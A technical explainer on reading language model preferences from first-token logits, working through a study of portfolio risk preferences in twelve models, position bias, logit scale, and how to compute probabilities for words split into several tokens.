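# Comparing First-Token Probabilities as a Measure of Language Model Preference

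## What is measured when two first tokens are compared

First-token comparison tests which of two answers a language model favours without having it write either one. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can give the model a question and two possible answers, read the probability of each answer's first token at the point where the answer would start, and record the answer whose first token is more probable as the model's preference.

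*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) described comparing first-token probabilities as the most common way to score multiple-choice tests, and noted that researchers had carried the format over to opinions on public issues. A faulty reading may show up as an oddly low score when a question has a correct answer, but a question of preference has none, so the researcher has to justify the reading some other way.

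### From logits to probabilities

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, a letter or a punctuation mark. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser splits text into tokens. Tokenisers differ between model families, so a word that is one token for one model may be two for another. All the tokens a model can produce make up its vocabulary, which in recent models often has more than 100,000 entries.

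Given a stretch of text, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Computer scientists call the single computation that leads from the text to the logits a forward pass. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how evenly the probability is spread. When τ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and when τ is very high, all tokens become about equally likely. At τ = 1 the formula uses the logits unchanged. To write text, the program draws a token from these probabilities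 (or takes the most likely one), adds it to the text and runs the model again. First-token comparison uses only the probabilities from the first run, before any token is drawn.

### The measurement step by step

The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, illustrate the format with a choice between two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt instructs the model to "reply with A or B only" and ends with the unfinished sentence "I choose Option". This is a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options, with no neutral answer or refusal.

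1. Write the prompt, with the question, the two options and their labels.
2. Fix the position where the answer begins. In the portfolio prompt it is the token after "Option"; in a chat model it is usually the token after the marker that opens the model's turn.
3. Run the model once, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary at that position.
4. Read the logits of the two tokens that begin the options, here "A" and "B".
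5. Subtract one from the other. The result is the logit gap.

The gap has a simple relation to the probabilities. Both options have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so in their ratio it cancels:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / τ

At temperature 1, the logit gap between the two tokens equals the natural logarithm of their probability ratio. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of about 0.69 means two to one, and a gap of about 2.3 means ten to one. Changing the temperature scales the log odds but doesn't change their sign, so the favoured option stays the same. Adding the same number to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

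The cancellation also means that the gap between "A" and "B" does not show how likely the model was to write any other token.

### What the gap leaves out

Suppose a model, asked a yes-or-no question, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.04 and "No" a probability of 0.01, with the remaining 0.95 spread over all other tokens. The ratio is 4 to 1, and the logit gap is log 4, or about 1.39. If the researcher rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, "Yes" gets 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. This looks like a clear preference for "Yes", even though 95% of the model's answers would begin with some other token.

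A second invented model puts a probability of 0.76 on "Yes", 0.19 on "No" and 0.05 on everything else. It has the same 4 to 1 ratio, the same gap of 1.39 and the same rescaled preference of 80%. The two models differ in the mass on the options, which is the total probability of the listed options' tokens. This is 0.05 for the first model and 0.95 for the second. If a study reports only the gap, readers can't tell these models apart.

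Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that a model trained to follow instructions may open with a conversational word like "Sure" or decline to answer a sensitive question. Such answers might make up the missing 95%. Some will reach "yes" a few words later, some will reach "no", and some will reach neither. The two logits are compatible with any proportions of the three. In the first invented model, the 80% describes only one answer in twenty. If some other token had a probability of, say, 0.30, a program that always takes the most likely token would never begin with "Yes" or "No".

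Buchanan and Foster report the mass on the options as the "completeness index". It runs from 0 to 1 but stays below 1 at any positive temperature, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit some probability. A researcher can force it to 1 by masking, or blocking, all tokens outside the menu. Masking doesn't change the gap, but it hides how far the model was from answering in the required form, so the mass is best recorded before masking.

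### Three other ways to ask

A researcher who cannot see the logits can give the model the same forced choice many times, allow one token in reply, and count the answers. At temperature 1, each token's share of the replies approaches the probability that a single forward pass gives exactly. Buchanan and Foster use this method for closed models, and estimate preferences only from replies that name one of the options. Precise estimates require many requests. With a true share of 80% and 100 valid replies, the standard error is still 4 percentage points. For the first invented model, in which one reply in twenty is valid, getting those 100 replies would take about 2,000 requests. The other 1,900 replies are useful for estimating how little probability the model puts on the options.

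In whole-string scoring, the researcher feeds the model the prompt followed by an option's full text, reads the probability of each token given those before it, and adds up the logarithms. This takes a separate pass for each option. Long options tend to score worse, because each further token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1. A common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that read images as well as text, taking the mean log probability of each of two candidate answers and subtracting one from the other. Whole-string scoring can handle options of several words, but it measures only the researcher's wording and leaves out the probability that the model would give the same answer in other words.

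In full-text evaluation, the model writes its answer and a person or program classifies it. This method comes closest to measuring what a user would see. For their comparison on 414 survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues labelled 2,070 answers by hand, 414 from each of five models, and trained a classifier on some of them. Searching the answers for the option's text classified 55% correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model classified 35% correctly when prompted without examples, 72% with four examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 labelled answers. Such models are small by 2026 standards, and more recent graders are larger. Fan and colleagues used one with 235 billion parameters. They also kept whole-string scores, because they reasoned that a written answer can hide a remaining preference for an answer the model didn't give.

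| Method | Cost per question | What the researcher observes | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token comparison | One forward pass | Exact odds between two opening tokens, and the mass on the options if all logits are available | Everything after the first token |
| Sampling a one-token choice | Many requests | Estimated odds and the share of invalid replies | Everything after the first token |
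| Whole-string scoring | One pass for each option | The probability of each option's exact wording | Other wordings of the same answer |
| Full-text evaluation | At least one complete answer, plus a grader | The answer itself, including refusals and qualifications | How close the other option came |

### Why use the first token at all

Much of the method's appeal is practical. One forward pass gives both probabilities, the result has no sampling noise, and nobody has to grade responses. It may be the only feasible way to run a study with thousands of pairs of options.

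The method also gives a graded value, whereas a written answer gives only one pick, and there is evidence that the grading carries information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models judge the quality of responses and checked the verdicts against human labels. They compared taking the judge's most likely token with averaging all the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, the most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On those tied pairs, the weighted average was still 72% accurate with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama.

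The judges in that experiment are models from 2024, and the task had human labels as its target. The experiment supports the claim that the less likely tokens hold usable information about quality. It does not show whether an 80–20 split over a model's own preferences holds comparable information, and human labels cannot settle that question.

First-token probabilities are also read before the model writes any reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi also had their judges write a brief explanation first, which made the probabilities more concentrated. When GPT-4o named the better of two responses on one test set, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. With the weighted average, judges that gave scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But judges that named the better response, which is the task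 nearest to first-token comparison, were mostly more accurate with it. So the immediate choice is a poor substitute for the one a model makes after reasoning. Buchanan and Foster openly accept this restriction and liken the one-token choice to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, associative judgement as opposed to deliberation.

### Which models allow the reading

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can read all of its logits. With a closed model, researchers can see only what the provider's interface returns. Buchanan and Foster, who worked with models available in June 2026, read logits only from open-weight models and sampled repeated choices from closed ones, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

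At OpenAI, access to log probabilities now depends on the model and on its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, which implies that a first-token reading remains possible there. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack it. For Astra, the company's most capable general model, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also explicitly rules out log probabilities and custom temperatures. Researchers can still sample Astra's answers, but each answer follows some reasoning, so the counts describe a different kind of choice.

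An interface that returns log probabilities may return only some of them. The specification in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* defines the relevant field as the number of most likely tokens returned at each position. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, an older OpenAI model. An option whose token ranks 21st would be missing from that list. The researcher would know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed, which bounds the gap but doesn't give its exact value.

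OpenAI has also begun to sell probabilities over options as a product. Its Decisions API, in general release since 22 October 2026, runs on GPT-6 Luna and returns no written text. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge, and the service assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95. This closely resembles first-token comparison, but the service has two drawbacks as a way to study Luna. It covers only the options that the developer has defined, so it doesn't show the probability that an ordinary reply would put elsewhere. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, also says that OpenAI retuned Luna for speed and cost, so the probabilities may differ from those of the ordinary model.

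### Three meanings of "preference"

Even if the logits are available and the gap between the two first tokens is large, "preference" can mean three things, and the logits directly establish only the weakest of them.

In the most minimal sense, a model prefers "A" to "B" if "A" has a higher logit than "B" at a given position after a given prompt. Comparing the two logits is enough to establish a preference in this sense.

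A preference can also be a stable ordering of options, one that stays the same when the wording, labels or order of the options changes. A single prompt cannot establish this, because logits are numbers and can always be ranked consistently. Contradictions can appear only between prompts, as when a model favours A over B in one, B over C in another, and C over A in a third. A trading partner could then take the model through these exchanges repeatedly and charge a fee for each. Buchanan and Foster, who interpret logits as utilities in the sense of economic choice theory, argue that a model can reason well and still have no stable preference, since skill at questions with correct answers does not settle a trade-off that has no correct answer.

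The most obvious threat to stability is position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place or label rather than its content. The usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. Suppose an option's content contributes c to the gap in its favour, coming first adds b, and coming second subtracts b. The gap is then c + b when the option comes first and c − b when it comes second. The average is c, but only if b is the same size in both orders.

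In the strongest sense, a preference is a disposition that guides action. Someone who says that a model prefers cautious investments usually expects it to invest cautiously when it manages an account, a setting very different from a prompt with two lettered options. A model could rank options consistently on a questionnaire and still act on other grounds when carrying out a task.

Getting from two logits to a claim of that kind, and then to a comparison between models, takes five inferences:

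- **From token to word.** The token has to stand for the option, which becomes doubtful when an option is several tokens long or when two options begin with the same one.
- **From first token to full answer.** The likelier opening has to lead to the answer the model would in fact write, and Wang, Ma and colleagues found that in some models it often does not.
- **From one prompt to the question in general.** The result has to hold when the researcher rewords the question or reorders the options.
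- **From choice to behaviour.** What the model picks from a list has to predict what it does when it acts.
- **From scores to a ranking of models.** Gaps from models with different tokenisers, and different mass on the options, have to measure the same thing. The usual check is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two measures put the same items in the same order; Spearman's rho is the common version.

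## Portfolio choices read from logits

A choice between two investment portfolios suits first-token comparison unusually well because the options are single letters, two numbers describe each portfolio completely, and the researcher can vary both numbers freely. Buchanan and Foster used such choices in their study, and tested whether each model's answers were consistent before estimating a preference from them. Buchanan (2026) explains why in a blog post about the paper, arguing that researchers should ask whether AI agents have consistent preferences at all before trying to impose preferences on them. The study makes the strongest case for the measure, partly because it includes a mathematical argument for treating logits as utilities, the numbers economists use to express how much a chooser values each option.

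### Softmax as utility plus noise

The argument comes from the economics of everyday choices. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on most days and drives on the others. A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility, based on factors such as price and travel time, and adds a random amount that varies from day to day. The commuter takes whichever option has the higher total that day. In the conditional logit model, which Buchanan and Foster credit to the economist Daniel McFadden, the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail.

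Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is a model of this type. The logits take the place of the fixed utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Each εᵢ is a separate draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The sampled token is the one with the highest total.

1. Token i beats token j when εⱼ is smaller than (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ.
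2. Hold εᵢ fixed. Because the draws are independent, the probability that token i beats every other token is the product of the separate probabilities.
3. Average this product over all the values that εᵢ can take. With the substitution t = exp(−εᵢ), the average becomes the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).
4. The integral equals 1/K. Multiplying its numerator and denominator by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula.

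The equivalence is exact. *FlashSampling* (2026) uses it to draw a model's next token without computing the softmax, by adding Gumbel noise to the logits and keeping the token with the largest total. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that the same trick works on a subset of the options, so it also covers a choice between "A" and "B" alone.

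However, the proof uses nothing about the logits except that they are numbers. It applies equally to a model that is completing a recipe, or to one that always favours "A" whatever the portfolios are. Calling the logits "utilities" on this basis alone only gives them a new name. To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster need a further assumption:

uᵢ(x) = κVᵢ(x) + ζ(x)

Here x is the prompt and Vᵢ is the value of option i. The prompt adds the same amount, ζ(x), to every logit, so ζ(x) cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The positive scale parameter κ converts value into logits. It has to be the same for every prompt; otherwise, a logit gap of 2 in one prompt and 1 in another would not mean that the first pair of options differed twice as much in value. For V to describe a stable preference, it has to depend on the portfolio itself, not on its label, its position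 or the other portfolios in the list.

Softmax guarantees neither condition. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) reaches a related result for a chooser observed at several times. If a fixed utility and a fixed bias explain all the choices, and only the amount of noise changes, then comparisons of how strongly the chooser prefers one thing to another must come out the same each time.

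Researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly, whereas an economist who studies commuters sees only their choices and has to infer the utilities under some assumption about the noise. The only noise in the model's choices is what the program adds when it draws a token. This removes one source of error found in studies of human subjects, but the assumption about κ and V remains.

### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

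Seven of the twelve models were open-weight: Qwen 3 (8 and 14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and Ministral 3 (8 billion). The five closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All of them answered without reasoning first. Some were already old when Buchanan and Foster ran the study in June 2026. For example, the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dated from the summer of 2024.

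The portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18%, in steps of one percentage point, and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, in steps of five. This makes 170 portfolios and more than 14,000 possible pairs. To estimate risk preferences, Buchanan and Foster selected 680 pairs for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones. They left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, and chose from the rest with an algorithm that favours large and varied differences in return and risk.

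For the open-weight models, the closing words "I choose Option" were the start of the model's own reply, so the next token completed the sentence. For the closed models, the words came at the end of the user's message, and Buchanan and Foster mostly sampled 20 to 50 answers per prompt, though Google's interface returned first-token log probabilities for some of the tests.

Every pair appeared a second time with the two portfolios swapped between the labels. Let Δu be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" in the original prompt, and Δu_mirror the same difference after the swap. The corrected gap is half the difference between the two:

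Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu_mirror)

Suppose that Δu is 1.9 and Δu_mirror is 0.9. The model favours "A" both times, although "A" stands for a different portfolio each time. The corrected gap is ½ (1.9 − 0.9), or 0.5, in favour of the portfolio labelled "A" in the original prompt. The position bias is half the sum of the two gaps, or 1.4. The correction assumes that this bias is equally large in both orders, but the two prompts alone are not enough to test that.

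### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster adapted six conditions for rational choice from economics and turned each into an index from 0 to 1.

| Index | What it measures | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The mass on the options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How equal the probabilities of "A" and "B" are when both describe the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
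| Monotonicity | How often the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | How often a model that favours a over b, and b over c, also favours a over c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | How often the preference changes sides as one portfolio goes, step by step, from worse than a reference portfolio to better | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How little the odds between two portfolios change when the list gains a third that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |

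The perfect monotonicity scores show that the models respond to the content of the options. In all 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the seven open-weight models also picked it, regardless of its label. But this is an easy test, because a model passes if it favours higher returns and lower risks, however it weighs one against the other.

Transitivity is harder to satisfy because the three comparisons come from separate prompts. The open-weight models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, so cycles were rare. Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest score for any model, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They estimated Haiku's probabilities from only 25 answers per prompt, so sampling error may explain some of its cycles. The transitivity scores are good evidence that the models order the portfolios consistently, at least after the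 correction for position.

A continuity score of 1 doesn't show that a model's preference changes gradually. The test goes from a portfolio the model ranks below the reference to one it ranks above, and the model passes if the gaps at the points in between are not all on the same side of zero. A model whose gap jumped from −5 to +5 between one of these points and the next would pass.

Most models put nearly all their probability on the letters A and B. The main exception is Llama 3.1 70B, which left about a quarter of it on other tokens, even though the prompt asked for only A or B and the reply already began with "I choose Option". Some of that probability may belong to formatting characters, such as asterisks, which Buchanan and Foster note some models place before the letter.

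The models did much worse when "A" and "B" described the same portfolio. An unbiased chooser would give each letter the same probability and score 1 on reflexivity. At temperature 1, the index is

reflexivity = 2 / (1 + exp |u_A − u_B|)

Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. For a single prompt, that score means that 1 + exp |u_A − u_B| equals 2,000, so the logit gap is 7.6 and the odds are 1,999 to 1 in favour of one label, although both labels stand for the same thing. A researcher who saw only this gap would report an overwhelming preference. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000, and only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.3. Claude's score is less precise than Gemma's because Buchanan and Foster sampled 20 answers per prompt from Claude, so a zero means only that all 20 named the same letter.

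Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that this bias also affects choices between different portfolios, which contradicts their claim that it appears only when the portfolios are identical. They argue that the bias has no economic consequence, since both letters lead to the same portfolio. But the appendix covers pairs in which one portfolio had the higher return and the other the lower risk. In 14% of these, the open-weight models chose the same letter in both orders, so their choice of portfolio depended on the order. The rate ran from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. For pairs that the models should value about equally, it averaged 42%. When the preference is weak, position bias therefore changes answers on the trade-offs needed to measure risk preference.

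The size of the bias also depends on the portfolios. For Qwen 3 14B, it averaged 1.38 logits over the pairs used for estimation. A constant bias of that size would give a reflexivity score of 0.40, but the model scored 0.001. For Qwen 3 8B, the average changed direction, from 0.30 towards "A" to 0.99 towards "B", when Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs at random. Mirroring can remove a bias that varies between pairs, as long as it is the same size in both orders of each pair.

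The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. Softmax prevents such violations only within a single prompt, and adding a third portfolio to the list creates a new prompt with new logits. The index applies the reflexivity formula to the change in log odds instead of the gap. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, while the best score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a factor of 1.17. These conversions are approximate because each score averages many comparisons. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which weakens the case for reading probabilities as graded values.

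### From gaps to risk aversion

To estimate a model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume a specific formula for the value of a portfolio:

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β says how heavily risk counts against a portfolio. A positive β means risk aversion, and a β of zero means that only the expected return matters. For the open-weight models, they fit this formula to the corrected gaps by regression:

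Δz = κΔμ − κβΔR

The coefficient on the difference in return is κ, and β is the negative of the coefficient on ΔR divided by κ. For the closed models, the estimates of κ and β are the values that make the observed counts of "A" and "B" most probable.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, so every model was risk-averse on this measure. The largest estimate was almost four times the smallest. R-squared, the share of variation in the gaps that the formula explains, ranged from 0.886 to 0.977 for the open-weight models. For the closed models, pseudo-R-squared, a related measure that is not directly comparable, ranged from 0.425 to 0.886. Buchanan and Foster also repeated the estimates for the open-weight models with two other wordings of the prompt, a compact one that lists the figures with little surrounding text and a neutral one that replaces words such as "choose" with synonyms.

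| Model | κ | β, original wording | β, compact wording | β, neutral wording | R-squared, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.939 |
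| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.886 |

The wording of the prompt hardly matters for Gemma 4, but it matters a great deal for the two models with the smallest κ, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 3 is the most risk-averse of the seven models with the original wording but only the fourth most with either of the others. Llama 3.1 8B is strongly risk-averse with the original wording, almost indifferent to risk with the more compact one, and more risk-averse than Ministral 3 with the neutral one. The finding that models are risk-averse is therefore more robust to changes in wording than their ranking is.

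The choice of pairs affects the fit too. When Buchanan and Foster drew 680 pairs at random from those in which neither portfolio was better on both counts, R-squared fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. Logits contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variation comes from something the value formula misses. The estimates of β were fairly stable, changing by no more than about 12%. But κ rose for all seven models, by 7% to 47%, although it should be the same for every prompt. The algorithm that chose the original pairs favoured large differences in value, so κ may have risen because the gap grows less than proportionally as that difference increases.

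In a further experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular risk attitude. On pairs not used in training, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The estimates are close, but by the standard errors reported, both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie within them. The result confirms that the estimator can recover a preference from logits that follow the value formula. But the training pushed the logit gaps towards that formula directly, so the experiment cannot show that an ordinary model's logits reflect a preference in the same way.

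### Comparing gaps between models

Even if the value formula is right, a larger gap in one model than in another doesn't mean a stronger preference. Take again the pair in which A has a return of 5% with a deviation of 10%, and B has 12% with 20%. For A, R is 10² + 5² = 125. For B, it is 20² + 12² = 544. The difference in value is therefore

V_A − V_B = (5 − 12) − β(125 − 544) = −7 + 419β

This is negative for any β below about 0.0167. All twelve estimates are lower than that, so every model should favour B, the riskier portfolio. Multiplying the difference by κ gives the logit gap. With the estimates rounded to three decimals, the results for two of the models are:

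- Ministral 3: 0.098 × (−7 + 419 × 0.011) = 0.098 × (−2.39) ≈ −0.23
- Llama 3.1 8B: 0.039 × (−7 + 419 × 0.009) = 0.039 × (−3.23) ≈ −0.13

The unrounded estimates give gaps of −0.22 for Ministral and −0.12 for Llama. Ministral has the higher β and is closer to choosing A, the safe portfolio, on the value scale, where B is ahead by 2.39 for Ministral and 3.23 for Llama. Llama's gap is smaller only because its κ is less than half of Ministral's, so a researcher who ranked the models by their gaps would wrongly conclude that Llama is more drawn to the safe portfolio.

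The problem is larger across all the open-weight models, where κ ranges from 0.039 to 1.482. An extra point of value multiplies the odds by 1.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.4 for Gemma 4. For the same two portfolios, Gemma's estimates imply a logit gap of about −7.6, roughly 60 times Llama's, although the estimated difference in value is only about 1.6 times as large.

Economists have the same difficulty with human choices. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that choice data identify only the product of the scale and the coefficients in the utility formula, so researchers usually set the unknown scale to 1. Reading the logits directly gives the exact size of the gap, but not how much value one logit represents. Buchanan and Foster can estimate κ only because they fix the unit of value by giving the expected return a coefficient of 1. A large κ might reflect stronger preferences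 between portfolios, or training that made the model's probabilities more extreme. The gaps would be the same in both cases.

Scale also affects the scores for reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because both indices use raw logits. Llama 3.1 8B scored far better than Gemma 4 on independence. Llama's score corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 logits, and Gemma's to 2.7. Dividing each shift by the model's κ reverses the order, giving roughly 4.2 points of value for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma. Llama's good score may therefore be due more to its small logits than to greater consistency.

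The training experiment gives some idea of how much scale affects the independence score. Buchanan and Foster trained three models towards the same β but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50. Multiplying the logits by 4 would by itself have lowered the score only to about 0.80. In this experiment, the value differences themselves were also less stable in the models with larger logits.

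These results suggest that the sign of a raw gap, after mirroring, shows which option a model favours in a given prompt. The sizes of two gaps from the same model are comparable to the extent that κ is constant, and the random pairs suggest it is only roughly constant. Gap sizes cannot be compared between models. A ratio such as β can be, because κ cancels, but only if the value formula fits both models and the prompt wording is the same. A different wording can reverse the result, as Ministral and Llama show.

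Without mirroring, position bias can change the sign of the logit gap and be mistaken for a risk attitude. On average over the estimation pairs, it added 0.38 to the gap in favour of "A" for Ministral and 0.17 for Llama, which is more than either model's gap in the worked example. Adding the bias to those gaps when the safe portfolio comes first gives about +0.16 for Ministral and +0.05 for Llama, so both models would favour the safe portfolio. Both would favour the risky portfolio if it came first.

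All these estimates describe choices made before any reasoning. In a small check, Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Position bias became stronger in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. The estimates of β fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3, and rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. Gemma 2 overtook Ministral 3 as the most risk-averse of the four. A ranking of models by their immediate choices may therefore not hold once the models reason first.

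Buchanan and Foster also limit their claims to one kind of decision, and point out that people's risk preferences vary across areas of life. Their estimates for language models come only from choices between annual portfolios, so they are not evidence that the same model would be equally cautious in other areas, such as insurance or medical treatment.

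## Options that are not single tokens

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare two sentences that differ in one word: "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". The second makes more sense, so a measure based on a language model's probabilities should favour it. But the tokeniser of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", with the preceding space included in the first token. After "I was a", both words therefore begin with the same token. A first-token comparison would subtract a logit from itself and give zero in any sentence. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by labelling their portfolios with single letters, but many researchers want to compare words.

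The obvious remedy is to read the second token as well. By the chain rule of probability, a sequence of tokens has the probability of the first token times that of each later token given the ones before it. With c for the text so far:

P(" mat", "ron" | c) = P(" mat" | c) × P("ron" | c, " mat")

The second factor is at most 1, so the product can never exceed P(" mat" | c). Even if the model gives "ron" a probability of 1, "matron" only ties with "mat". Oh and Schuler point out that part of the penalty for the odd word "mat" wrongly falls on the next word, " in", because "ron" takes some of the probability at the position after " mat".

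### Word probabilities that add up to more than one

Oh and Schuler use an extreme case to prove that these products are not valid word probabilities. Suppose the model gives " mat" a probability of 1, and then gives "ron" a probability of 1. The word "mat" scores 1 and "matron" scores 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 2, although the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1.

The error arises because P(" mat" | c) is the probability that the next word begins with the token " mat", which covers "mat", "matron" and every other word with that first token. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently found the same error. In their example, the probability of the token " mark" includes the probability of "marker".

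The calculation lacks the probability that the word stops. Most tokenisers attach the space to the front of a word, so only the next token shows whether the word has ended: " in" starts a new word, while "ron" continues the old one. Let E(c) be the total probability, after the text c, of all tokens that start a new word, and let E(c, w) be the same total after c and the word w. Both papers derive this correction:

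P(w | c) = P(tokens of w | c) × E(c, w) / E(c)

If "ron" always follows " mat", E(c, "mat") is 0, so the score of "mat" falls to 0. Oh and Schuler also prove that the corrected probabilities sum to 1. One-token words share the probability that the second token starts another word. Two-token words share the probability that the second token continues the word and the third starts another. Longer words divide up the rest in the same way.

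A comparison of two options, A and B, needs only half of the correction. Both follow the same prompt, so E(c) is the same for both and cancels:

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(tokens of A | c) × E(c, A)] / [P(tokens of B | c) × E(c, B)]

Each option keeps its own end-of-word factor. For "mat" and "matron", P(" mat" | c) cancels as well:

P("mat" | c) / P("matron" | c) = E(c, "mat") / [P("ron" | c, " mat") × E(c, "matron")]

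"Mat" and "matron" both start with the token " mat", so the probability that a first-token comparison reads doesn't affect which word is more likely. Suppose that after " mat" the model gives "ron" a probability of 0.90 and all tokens that start a new word a combined 0.08, and that the word always ends after "ron". "Matron" is then about 11 times as likely as "mat". Multiplying the token probabilities without including the probability that the word ends would put "mat" slightly ahead.

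Researchers also have to decide which tokens mark the end of a word. An option is often the last word of a reply, so the next token may be a full stop or the marker that ends the text, and neither begins with a space. Pimentel and Meister include the end marker, and note that treating punctuation as a word boundary means adding those tokens too. A calculation that omits these tokens would treat a finished answer as incomplete. Oh and Schuler expect their correction to matter most at the ends of phrases and clauses, where a model is likely to predict punctuation.

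When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with the correction, some measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not. Those analyses pooled many words, whereas a forced choice compares only two, so an error in either word's probability can decide the result.

### Three scores and two winners

The scores can disagree, as in this invented example. A model has to complete the sentence "I choose to" with "cooperate" or "defect". Its tokeniser splits "cooperate" into " cooper" and "ate", but has a single token for " defect". The model gives " cooper" a probability of 0.30. After " cooper", it gives "ate" a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest over several other endings. It gives " defect" a probability of 0.20, with a 0.9 chance that the word ends there. For simplicity, the example assumes that "cooperate" always ends after "ate".

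| Score | "cooperate" | "defect" | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.20 | "cooperate" |
| Whole word, with its end-of-word factor | 0.30 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | "defect" |
| Mean log probability per token | ½ (log 0.30 + log 0.5) ≈ −0.95 | log 0.20 ≈ −1.61 | "cooperate" |

Only the whole-word score is the probability of the word. Of 100 replies sampled at temperature 1, on average about 15 would begin with "cooperate" and 18 with "defect".

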